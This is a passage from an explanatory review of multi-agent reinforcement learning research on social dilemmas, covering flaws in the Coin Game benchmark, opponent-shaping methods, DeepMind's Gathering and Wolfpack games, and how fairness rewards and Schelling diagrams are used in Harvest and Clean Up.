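GS had the highest score in the Coin Game, even though it can't remember a defection and so should be unable to punish one. When Khan and colleagues let the partners learn for 5,000 episodes, its lead over Shaper shrank, with GS scoring 5.38 and Shaper 5.21, so the safer conclusion is that memory gave no advantage.

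Their explanation is that the current picture often reveals what the players have just done. One such case works as follows:

1. Both players step onto the same blue coin at the same moment, and the rules let both collect it.
2. Blue has taken its own coin, but red has taken blue's, so red has defected.
3. A new blue coin appears on a random square. One time in nine, it lands on the square where the two players are standing.
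4. The next picture shows both players and a blue coin on one square. After the start of an episode, the rules allow no other way for this to happen, so blue can tell from the picture alone that red has just defected.

Chance could produce a similar picture at the start of an episode. Khan and colleagues put the probability that all the objects start on one square at 0.12%. If the starting positions are independent, the probability that both players start on the blue coin's square is 1 in 81, which is higher but still small. A policy that treats the picture as a sign of defection would therefore rarely be wrong.

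This shows that an agent could retaliate without memory, but not that GS did. Khan and colleagues don't report how often GS relied on such clues, or how it would have scored without them. GS may also have earned many of its points by taking its partner's coins. In either case, a high score in the Coin Game is not good evidence that an agent remembers and responds to its partner's past behavior.

### Partners who never learn

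The game has a second fault, which can make an agent seem to influence its partner when it has only kept the partner from learning. Late in training, the agent has played the game many times, while each new partner starts with a nearly random policy. On a grid of nine squares, the agent can reach every coin first. The partner then never collects a coin and gets little evidence that collecting coins is rewarded.

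The scores would look like successful exploitation. If the agent takes ten coins, five of each color, and its partner takes none, the agent gets 10 points and the partner −10. An observer might conclude that the agent had taught its partner to give way.

Khan and colleagues noticed this problem and changed what the agents see, so that each agent always appears at the center of its own picture. Beginners then learned to collect about as many coins as their trained opponents. The researchers recommend checking for this problem before crediting an agent with shaping. As a control, they also had a new learner face a fixed agent that had trained with another independent learner. The fixed agent knew how to collect coins but had never learned to shape anyone, and it scored only 0.70, so skill at collecting coins is not enough to explain Shaper's 4.63.

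### The same methods in a larger game

IPD in the Matrix, which Khan and colleagues adapted from Melting Pot, takes place on an 8×8 grid with two kinds of coin, Cooperate and Defect. When an agent hits another with a beam and both hold coins, they receive the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's mix of coins sets its probability of cooperating, so an agent with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with a probability of 25%. The agents then see each other's coins for five steps. Then they move to new squares and the coins return.

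In this game Shaper scored 22.44 and GS only 16.16. Several differences in design help to explain why the order changed:

- Each agent sees only part of the grid and, except during those five steps, only its own coins. An agent without memory therefore loses most of the evidence about its partner's past choices.
- Khan and colleagues randomized the positions of the coins, which Melting Pot keeps fixed. They had found that agents can manage without memory even in a large game if it is too predictable.
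- Agents can't earn anything until both hold a coin. An agent that stops its partner from learning to collect coins therefore lowers its own score.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, though. M-FOS has memory and still scored slightly below GS, and Shaper's network had more than five times as many parameters as GS's. Stronger evidence that memory helps comes from a version of the larger game with the payoffs of matching pennies, where one player wins what the other loses. GS, which has no memory, scored 0 there and so gained no advantage over a partner that could keep adjusting, while Shaper and M-FOS scored 0.14 and 0.11.

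### Shaping often means exploitation

An agent can shape its partner without cooperating with it. In the Coin Game, the partners of Shaper and GS lost points on average, so they did worse than independent learners do with each other. Of the three methods, only M-FOS left its partner better off. M-FOS agents had the lowest scores of their own but the highest social welfare, since agent and partner together earned 5.40 points per episode, compared with about 1.3 for each of the other two pairs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies shaping to language models in matrix games and treats the shaper's higher scores as evidence that it influenced its opponent.

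In IPD in the Matrix, Shaper greatly helps its partner, but its method depends on the map. Early in the series, it picks up almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins. The partner then finds mostly Cooperate coins, earns some reward with them and learns to prefer them. This is cooperation by the usual measures, but it begins with one agent removing the other's opportunity to defect. The same tactic would probably fail on a map with an unlimited supply of Defect coins.

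Scores also change greatly with the partner. Khan and colleagues paired their trained agents with one another in IPD in the Matrix and switched learning off. All the agents had trained against independent learners, so these partners were new to them. Each row shows the points one method earned against each of the three partners.

| Agent | Against Shaper | Against GS | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
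| Shaper | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| GS | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

GS earned 20.23 against Shaper and nothing against another GS agent. M-FOS did well only against another M-FOS agent. Shaper had the highest average, which somewhat supports Khan and colleagues' view that its policies are more robust, but its score ranged from 7.32 to 28.61. None of these numbers alone would fairly measure how well a method cooperates.

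A tournament in the Coin Game itself gave a similar result in November 2026. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) entered five methods. Shaper came first against the other methods and last when it played copies of itself. Against an independent learner, it earned 0.534 points per step while the learner lost 0.754. These scores sum to less than zero, so more coins must have gone to the wrong player than to their owner.

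Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating its policy. In the Coin Game, the rule it learned was almost identical to ordinary independent learning, but DUOS still came third of five. An agent can therefore do reasonably well in this game without shaping other agents.

### LOLA and the later use of the game

The earlier report that LOLA agents learn to reciprocate in the Coin Game has not held up well. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that the original code always gave the coin to red when both players reached it at the same time. They write that this error and others make the original results impossible to reproduce. In their corrected version, LOLA agents soon learned to defect. Agents using their new method, POLA, mostly took their own coins and came close to the highest cooperative score.

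Part of the explanation may be that LOLA is sensitive to parameterization, meaning how the numbers inside an agent encode its policy. Zhao and colleagues showed this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. After a round of mutual cooperation, LOLA agents always cooperated when their policy was a table of five probabilities, never when the same set of policies was encoded in different coordinates, and 41% of the time when they used neural networks. POLA is much less sensitive to the encoding because it penalizes changes in behavior instead of changes in the underlying numbers.

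Zhao and colleagues didn't run this comparison in the Coin Game. There they used a newer version of LOLA, a different type of network and shorter episodes, and any of these changes might have contributed to LOLA's failure. Dependence on parameterization is therefore well supported for the matrix game but only plausible for the Coin Game.

The evidence for POLA is also narrower than later descriptions suggest. In the Coin Game, Zhao and colleagues tested whether POLA agents resist exploitation by pairing them with one scripted player that always heads for the nearest coin. The agents defected against it, as reciprocating agents should. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) summarizes the result as "non exploitable cooperation". A test against one scripted player can't establish that, because an opponent that learns might find weaknesses that a fixed script would not.

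Researchers continued to use the Coin Game after Khan and colleagues published their criticism, but they used different versions of it. Lee and colleagues ran their tournament on the implementation that Khan and colleagues had released, which keeps one coin of each color on the grid and lasts 16 steps. Zhao and colleagues tested their methods in a version with a single coin of alternating color and 50 steps.

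Before their tournament, Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier results. They tested whether the method of Zhou and colleagues led an independent learner to take mostly its own coins. The learner passed this check in all four runs, but a pair of independent learners also passed in one of two control runs, so Lee and colleagues called the check uninformative. They also repeated the procedure Lu and colleagues had used to get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, and only one of three runs reached their target.

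*VS-Bench* (2025) uses a 5×5 version to test models that take in images and text. Each image shows the grid and, beside it, a count of how often each player has taken each kind of coin. A model can therefore see its partner's past defections in the current image, so success in this version doesn't require memory either.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) tested a new method for reciprocity in matrix games and a small version of Clean Up, but not in the Coin Game. Computing time may be one reason why others keep the Coin Game. A single run took Zhao and colleagues about a day on one graphics processor, while Khan and colleagues needed about five days on eight processors for each method in IPD in the Matrix. Lee and colleagues suggest testing their own method in Harvest and Clean Up next.

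## Gathering and Wolfpack

In the Coin Game, it is easy to tell which act harms the partner, and any agent that can walk to a coin can carry it out. Many real conflicts are harder because people must learn how to cooperate with others or exploit them, as well as whether to. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues built this difficulty into two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, and introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for games of this kind. Researchers still use their definition. For example, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) applies it to groups of language models that share a resource.

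### From a long game to four payoffs

In a matrix game, cooperating is one of two available choices. In a Markov game, an agent can only step, turn, fire or wait, so a researcher first has to decide which policies count as cooperation. The definition therefore has three parts: a Markov game, a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting policies. Let V(π, π′) be the total discounted reward that a player using policy π can expect against a partner using π′, from a given starting state. If C is a cooperative policy and D a defecting one, the four payoffs are

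R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D).

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these payoffs meet the four conditions that define a social dilemma in a matrix game.

Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs by having trained agents play each other:

1. They trained some agents under conditions that produce cooperative behavior and others under conditions that produce defection.
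2. For each of the two players, they drew one policy from each group.
3. They matched these policies against each other for an episode and entered the rewards in the corresponding cells of a two-by-two table.
4. They repeated this with new draws until the averages stopped changing.

The resulting empirical payoff table shows what would happen if each player picked one policy at the start and kept to it. It does not show how hard either policy was to learn, an omission that turned out to be important.

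### Gathering

Gathering is the apple game mentioned earlier, in which agents learned to fire a beam at each other even though hits earn nothing. Two agents play for 1,000 steps per episode. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps, and two hits remove a rival. Each agent learned independently using a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Leibo explained in TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us* that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer what a rival intended. This largely rules out reciprocity as an explanation for any peace between them.

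The researchers varied how long apples took to regrow and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They measured aggression by how often agents fired the tagging beam, counting only the time when both agents were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples regrew slowly and when tagging removed a rival for longer. Most of these differences appeared early in training. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

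How much an agent gains by removing its rival depends on how fast apples grow and how long the rival is gone. Suppose each of two agents can collect at most 10 apples in 100 steps. If 20 or more grow in that time, each agent collects all it can, and removing the rival gains it nothing. If only 10 grow, the agents get about 5 each, so removing the rival for all 100 steps gains an agent about 5 apples. Removing it for 10 steps gains about half an apple, which may not make up for the time spent aiming.

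To build the payoff table, Leibo and colleagues took their cooperators from settings where apples were plentiful and tagged agents were removed briefly, and their defectors from settings where apples were scarce and removals were long. They then estimated a separate table for each combination of apple abundance and removal length. Some combinations formed no dilemma, and most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed is the gain from removing a peaceful rival and taking all the apples. Fear arises because a peaceful agent never gets time alone with the apples when facing an aggressive one, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some.

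### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius, a set distance from the prey, receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are within it. The premise is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can guard it.

Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the size of the team bonus, and measured cooperation by the average number of wolves per capture. This average rose when either setting was increased. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. In some cases they met first and hunted together, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other.

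The result for the bonus is easier to interpret than the result for the radius, because changing the radius also changes which captures count as joint. If one wolf captures the prey while its partner is five squares away, the capture counts as joint with a radius of six and as lone with a radius of four, even though the wolves behaved identically. Some of the rise in measured cooperation with a larger radius may therefore come from how the game counts captures.

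The cooperators in the payoff table came from settings with a large radius and bonus, and the defectors came from settings with a small radius and bonus. Depending on the settings, the resulting game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

### A larger network has opposite effects

Both games can thus reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, so anyone looking only at the payoff tables would expect agents to behave similarly in both. Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the games.

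| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| They give more weight to future rewards | More | More |
| They learn from a larger store of past experience | Less | Less |
| They have a larger neural network | More | Less |

The last row is the central result. The researchers explain it by saying that a larger network helps an agent learn whichever skill is harder. In Gathering, defection is harder because an agent has to aim at a moving rival, while it can collect apples almost without regard to the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because two wolves have to coordinate their movements, while a lone wolf only has to chase the prey. Adjusting the payoffs in a matrix game could not produce this reversal, because both choices there are equally easy to carry out.

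This explanation fits the results, but Leibo and colleagues did not test it separately, for example by making the beam easier to aim and checking whether network size then mattered less. They also compared only two network sizes, across a range of apple supplies and team bonuses, not all of which form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Still, payoffs alone seem unlikely to explain why the same change to the agents had opposite effects.

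The first row of the table is also surprising given the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where reciprocity works only if players care enough about the future. In Gathering, agents that cared more about the future were more aggressive. Firing the beam takes time now but brings more apples later, so patient agents are more willing to do it. Patience favors cooperation only if defectors can expect to be worse off later for defecting, and these agents had no memory with which to keep track of who had defected.

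A larger store of experience had the opposite effect in Gathering, probably because it gave agents more practice at dodging the beam, which seems to improve more with practice than aiming does.

### Peace without restraint

When apples were very abundant, even the most patient agents left each other alone. In such settings, which Leibo and colleagues call "paradisiacal", apples return faster than an agent can collect them, so it has no reason to tag anyone. These agents were not showing restraint, because restraint means passing up a possible gain and tagging offered none. They differed from the aggressive agents only in the setting where they had trained, so they would probably learn to tag if their training continued on a map with few apples. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a related case in the game Harvest, where agents come to preserve the apple supply by removing rivals with a beam,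 without any voluntary restraint.

The payoff tables don't show what the peaceful agents would do if they had an incentive to attack. To build the tables, the researchers placed peaceful agents on maps with scarce apples, but they only recorded the agents' scores and did not test whether the agents would go on to learn aggression. An agent that didn't fire in such a match may just never have learned to aim.

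The word "cooperation" poses a related problem. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so a researcher has to choose a behavior, measure it and set thresholds. In Gathering, a policy counts as cooperative if it fires less often than one threshold, as defecting if it fires more often than a second, higher threshold, and as neither if it falls in between. In practice, they sorted policies by training environment, on the grounds that some environments produce low aggression and others high. A "cooperator" in their Gathering table is therefore roughly an agent trained where apples were plentiful.

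*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) later adopted the same measure. Its agents judge how cooperative an opponent is in a fruit-gathering game mainly by how often it fires its beam. But a beam that misses does a rival little harm, and an agent could harm its rival without firing, for example by blocking its path to the apples.

Cooperation can also be defined by results. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, count policies as cooperative if they maximize the two players' combined reward. They train cooperative policies on the sum of both players' rewards, and defecting policies on each player's own reward in the same game. Their agent plays a version of tit-for-tat. At each step, it estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the total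 gain passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough to make the departure unprofitable. A partner can therefore act unusually without provoking retaliation, as long as it gains nothing by doing so.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, also train cooperators on a shared reward and defectors on individual rewards. This is better than sorting agents by environment, because both groups learn on the same map. A drawback, which Lerer and Peysakhovich mention, is that people care about how a reward is divided as well as how large it is, and a pair in which one player takes everything can still have the highest total. Willis and colleagues also judge cooperation by the group's total reward. They use it to estimate the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, with the rest going to its co-players, while the group still does as well as a team with one shared reward.

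None of these definitions identifies a motive. Agents on a map with unlimited apples would count as cooperative under all of them.

### What the researchers claimed

The influence of the environment was the researchers' own finding, so it would be unfair to present it as an objection to their work. They set out to describe how learned behavior changes with conditions such as the supply of apples. Leibo told reporters that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends strongly on the environment. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) goes further, arguing that the environments in which agents learn limit how clever they can become.

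The 2017 paper also warns that anyone modeling a real conflict has to decide whether it is more like Gathering, where cooperation is easier to learn, or more like Wolfpack, where defection is easier. The payoffs alone are not enough to decide this.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a blog post for a wider audience (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), makes some bolder claims than the paper. It treats the agents as an approximation to the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and suggests that such models could help people understand and control the economy, traffic and the health of the planet. The paper calls the agents' rationality bounded and says that the model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". Understanding and controlling economies and traffic may be a reasonable research goal, but two games on small grids are very little evidence that such models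 could help.

Some readers overstated what the work showed, and others understated it. ScienceAlert's *Google Deep Mind has learned to become highly aggressive in stressful situations* warned of "all-out war" between AI systems with competing goals. This claim about deployed systems rests on a game whose designers supplied the weapon and created the shortage. The software writer Mike Loukides made roughly this point in *Artificial intelligence* (2017), writing that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment, because agents in a game that allows shooting will naturally shoot.

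That goes too far, because the beam was available in every run but the agents used it much more in some settings than in others, and the experiment shows which. *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from the REINS research project at Utrecht, found the results unsurprising for a different reason: "Of course it all depends on the game." But the post reverses the two results, saying that more capable agents cooperated more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, which suggests the results were less obvious than it claims.

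### Eight versions of one Stag Hunt

Gathering and Wolfpack differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) makes a more controlled comparison by keeping the rewards the same and changing the game's dynamics.

Two agents share a 5×5 grid with a stag and two plants. If they step onto the stag's square together, each gets 25 points. An agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1 point, and a plant is worth 2. An episode ends once both agents have received a reward of some kind. The researchers varied whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag walked toward the nearest agent or moved at random. They trained five pairs of independent learners in each of the eight resulting versions.

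In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, they went almost entirely for plants and scored about 4 combined, when 50 was possible. The stag moved at random in all three. Training up to twelve times as long, with many other learning settings, did not help.

The agents could hunt in these three versions, though. Yasir and colleagues trained new pairs with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each step, then restored the original rewards. These agents hunted together far more often. The researchers used them as cooperators and the plant-eaters as defectors, and estimated the payoffs using the method of Leibo and colleagues. The table shows the first player's payoffs, with the last column calculated from them.

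| Agents start | Stag starts | R | T | P | S | Hunting pays if the partner hunts more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 15.29 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 10% |
| Random | Fixed | 10.76 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.45 | 14% |
| Random | Random | 8.38 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.42 | 19% |

All three are Stag Hunts, with slight fear and no greed. Even in the last row, an agent would do better hunting than foraging if its partner hunted only one time in five. Yasir and colleagues call mutual foraging the "risk-dominant" outcome, meaning the safer one. By the usual definition, the risk-dominant choice does better against a partner who is equally likely to do either, and here that is hunting by a wide margin. The payoffs therefore give agents little reason to end up foraging.

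Another of their experiments makes fear an even less likely explanation. They trained a single policy to control both agents and maximize their combined reward, so there was no partner to distrust. It did poorly in the same three versions. The agents seem to have had trouble discovering how to catch a stag together. Leibo and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for Wolfpack.

Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to the complexity of the environment, meaning the amount of randomness. This explanation is only partly convincing. Agents did learn to hunt in a fourth version with a randomly moving stag, where they started in fixed corners and the stag started anywhere. That version has more randomness than the one in the first row of the table, where they failed. The stag's movement also changes more than randomness, because agents have less coordinating to do when the stag walks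 toward them. The evidence does clearly show that a change in how the stag moves can determine whether agents cooperate, even when the rewards stay the same.

### Help that nobody can see

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), Malenfant and Richards removed the conflict of interest and made cooperation difficult in another way. Two agents each have a locked door, and there is one key. An agent gets 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 point if both doors are opened. To earn the shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or never touched it. Malenfant and Richards call this unseen help a hidden gift.

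An agent loses nothing by dropping the key, since it has no further use for it. Yet agents trained with each of the nine learning methods the researchers tried opened both doors less often than agents moving at random. With several methods, agents learned to open single doors but almost never dropped the key afterwards. An observer who counted dropped keys, as others have counted beam shots, might well call these agents selfish, although selfishness could not have been why they kept the key.

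Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem. The researchers then let each agent also see its own last action. All the agents already had some memory, so they could now connect a later reward with having dropped the key. With this change, agents using a plain policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them, often opened both doors. The three more elaborate methods tested in the same way still failed, and Malenfant and Richards could not fully explain why. The effect of the extra information thus depended on the learning method, much as the effect of a larger network depended on the game.

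Even the successful agents were erratic. Malenfant and Richards made the agents' learning steadier with a correction that was inspired by LOLA, the opponent-shaping rule, but uses only the agent's own policy. With LOLA itself, agents reached a similar median success rate but learned less steadily. The correction works only if the designer can split the reward in advance into an individual part and a collective part. That is easy in the task with two doors and one key, but in Gathering every point comes from an apple that one agent takes for itself.

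## Commons Harvest, Clean Up and Externality Mushrooms

In a larger group, each member bears only a small part of the harm it does, so selfish behavior hurts it less than it would in a pair. Researchers have studied this problem in the gridworlds Commons Harvest (often just Harvest), Clean Up and Externality Mushrooms. All three are now part of Melting Pot, and their designers intended each to create a conflict between an agent's own reward and the group's.

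### Three temptations

In Harvest, each apple is worth 1 point, and apples regrow faster when more of them are left nearby. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* version (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.025 per step if at least three apples remain within two squares, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains, and 0 if none do. An agent alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but an agent in a group has a reason to take it sooner, because another agent may take it first.

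In Clean Up, the group needs some agents to clean the river, rather than to hold back from harvesting as in Commons Harvest. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing above a certain level of pollution. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others.

In Externality Mushrooms, agents choose which mushrooms to eat. The table shows what each kind of mushroom is worth when five agents play. An agent can't move while it digests.

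| Mushroom | Total reward | Who gets it | Eater's share | Steps to digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | The eater | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 2 | All five equally | 0.4 | 5 |
| Blue | 3 | The other four | 0 | 10 |

Eating a fourth kind of mushroom, orange, takes 0.1 points from the eater and destroys some of the red mushrooms, so agents can use it to punish those that eat red. Red appears to be the tempting choice.

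Self-interested learners do not always ruin the commons, but a recovery in their total harvest can be misleading. In 2017, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues trained independent learners in an early version of Harvest (*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*). After about 900 episodes, the agents collected apples so efficiently that they stripped the map. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. Their total harvest later recovered to slightly above its original level.

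As in the earlier Harvest case, the agents preserved apples by removing rivals with a beam for 25 steps at a time, not by learning restraint. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably. On maps with walled areas that one agent could defend, rewards became more unequal, because the first agent to learn to keep others out could hold its area for a long time.

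### Rewarding fairness and influence

Researchers then tried to get cooperation by changing what the agents want. In 2018, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, introduced Clean Up and gave agents an extra penalty for unequal rewards. Agent i, one of N, learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

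where rᵢ is its ordinary reward, each sum runs over the other agents j, and e is an agent's recent reward, with older rewards counting for less. The α term penalizes an agent for being behind the others, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt.

They got their best results with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05, a hundredfold difference. Suppose that one of five agents has a recent reward of 2 and the other four have 1 each. If the leader has the guilt term, it loses 0.05 points per step. If the others have the envy term, each of them loses 1.25 points per step, more than an apple is worth.

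When all five agents in Clean Up had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's reward rose. Envy did not help. In Harvest, the guilt term helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Agents in these versions can fine each other, and the envious agent fined those that took too much, though the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. When the researchers delayed the guilt and envy penalties, the benefits disappeared. They concluded that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning, because an agent receives the penalty long before the apples run out.

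Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that earlier social rewards were either hand-made for one environment or required agents to see what the others earned. Their agents get a bonus for influencing others instead. After agent k acts, the method works out what agent j would probably have done if k had acted differently. It averages over these alternatives and pays k according to how far j's actual probabilities differ from that average:

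cₖ = Σ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ].

The sum runs over the other agents, s is what j observes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If j would go left with probability 0.9 after k's action, but only 0.5 on average, k's bonus is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If k's action does not affect j's choice, the bonus is zero.

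Groups that included agents with this bonus earned significantly more in both Harvest and Clean Up than groups of ordinary learners, and Jaques and colleagues inferred that the agents had learned to cooperate better. One of their examples suggests a different explanation for some of the gain. In a Clean Up run, the agent with the bonus moved only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether apples had appeared. That helps the group find apples, but it doesn't show that any agent gave up more reward to clean the river. Jaques and colleagues also acknowledged that influence need not be cooperative, and that the result may depend on the environment and the weight given to the bonus.

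### What emerges when the motive is supplied

Nobody rewarded these agents for cleaning a river or sparing an apple, so in one sense their cooperation was emergent. Inequity aversion came close to rewarding it, though. An agent with the guilt term loses reward when it is ahead of the others, and Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce that loss, because it makes apples grow for the others. An envious agent loses reward when it is behind, and it can reduce that loss by fining the leader. The agents were given these motives and learned which action served them in each game. The influence bonus is unrelated to apples or fairness, so agents trained with it discovered more for themselves.

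Researchers defend such rewards as models of human preferences. Hughes and colleagues took their formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had used it to explain why people in laboratory games often turn down unfair offers or contribute to a common fund. Many people seem to dislike inequality, so an agent that also dislikes it may be a better model of a person than a purely selfish one. The experiment then tests whether this preference is enough to sustain cooperation when people also have to learn how to cooperate. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar justification for a reward that mixes altruism and fairness.

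This defense is good if the conclusion is about people, although it would be stronger if the coefficients had been measured in people. Hughes and colleagues instead searched for the values that worked best. The defense is weaker for conclusions about artificial agents, because developers choose their rewards.

Inequity aversion may also not work widely. Wei and colleagues tested it in a harder, two-agent Clean Up in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both inequity-averse agents cleaned regularly in only 2 of 10 runs, compared with 9 of 10 for Wei and colleagues' own method. The inequity-averse pairs earned 0.14 points per step, barely more than the 0.12 for selfish pairs, and in Harvest they did slightly worse than selfish pairs. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and Hughes and colleagues had used five agents. Still, a dislike of inequality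 doesn't guarantee cooperation, even in the games where it first succeeded.

### Schelling diagrams

All of this work assumes that the games are social dilemmas. Researchers can check this for two players with a table of four payoffs, but the table becomes unwieldy with more players. Perolat et al. and Hughes et al. therefore used a Schelling diagram, which shows what a player would earn by cooperating or by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate.

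A public goods game is a simple example. Each of seven players has $1 and either keeps it or puts it into a fund. The organizer triples the fund and divides it equally among all seven, whether they contributed or not. If m of the other players contribute, a player who contributes ends up with 3(m + 1)/7 dollars, and a player who keeps the dollar ends up with 1 + 3m/7 dollars.

| Others who contribute | Contributor gets | Non-contributor gets |
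|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.43 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $1.71 | $2.29 |
| 6 | $3.00 | $3.57 |

A player is always 57 cents better off keeping the dollar, yet everyone gets $3 if all contribute and only $1 if nobody does. Plotted against the number of other players who contribute, the payoffs for keeping and contributing would be two rising parallel lines, with the line for keeping on top.

In a Markov game, researchers have to supply the cooperating and defecting policies before they can draw the diagram's lines. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues imposed cooperation by preventing the cooperators from taking apples where few were left. In Clean Up, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the other agents a small share in the group's reward. The resulting diagrams show that these two kinds of policy form a dilemma. This is narrower than the paper's claim that the diagrams "prove that our environments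 are indeed social dilemmas", because ordinary learners might never arrive at either kind of policy.

Perolat and colleagues had already found that the diagram can change as agents become more skilled, even when the map and rules stay the same. The agents then face a different strategic problem. The study compared agents that use the beam with agents that don't. Early in training, both kinds earned less whenever another agent gave up the beam. Late in training, an agent always earned more by using the beam, although the group would have done best if seven agents had not used it. Once more than five agents had given up the beam, each further one that did so helped the remaining beam users and hurt the agents that didn't use it.

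Language models can supply the policies more easily. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) made diagrams for open-ended versions of both games by telling some model agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. Both games qualified as dilemmas. As with the forced policies, this result holds for agents given those instructions and may not hold for agents that learn from reward.

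### How selfish can agents be and still cooperate?

A Schelling diagram can show that a dilemma exists, but researchers may also want to know how severe it is. Willis and colleagues measured this in all three games by having agents share their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others, so it learns from

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ Rⱼ,

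where the sum runs over the other agents. At s = 1 an agent is fully selfish. At s = 1/n it gives every agent's reward the same weight as its own, so it works for the group's total. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. A low level means that agents must share a lot before cooperation pays.

The level is easy to calculate for a public goods game in which the organizer multiplies the fund by k. A player who contributes $1 gives up that dollar, and then everyone receives k/n. Of its own net change, k/n − 1, the player keeps the fraction s. The others each gain k/n and pass on part of it, and those parts add up to (1 − s)k/n. The contributor's total gain is therefore

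s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)k/n = k/n − s.

Contributing pays when s is below k/n. With k = 3, this limit is 3/7 (about 0.43) for seven players and 0.75 for four, so the same fund is a much milder dilemma in a smaller group. Willis and colleagues also consider a fund that multiplies later contributions by less. If it triples the first 50 cents from each player but only doubles the rest, seven players will contribute 50 cents each when s is between 0.29 and 0.43, and the full dollar only when s is below 0.29.

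No such formula exists for the three gridworlds, so the researchers estimated the level by training agents:

1. They started with one agent and added others gradually, up to seven in Harvest and Clean Up and five in Mushrooms. Each agent had its own neural network, learned from its own reward alone and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm.
2. They then lowered s in steps and continued training. Starting from selfish policies made the test harder, since the agents had to abandon habits that were already earning them reward.
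3. They repeated everything with five random seeds and chose the largest s at which the group's reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured.

The self-interest level (s) was between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. In a group of seven, an agent with s = 0.29 gives its own apple about two and a half times as much weight as an apple collected by any one other agent, and an agent with s = 0.25 gives it twice as much. In Harvest, the average group reward rose abruptly from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29.

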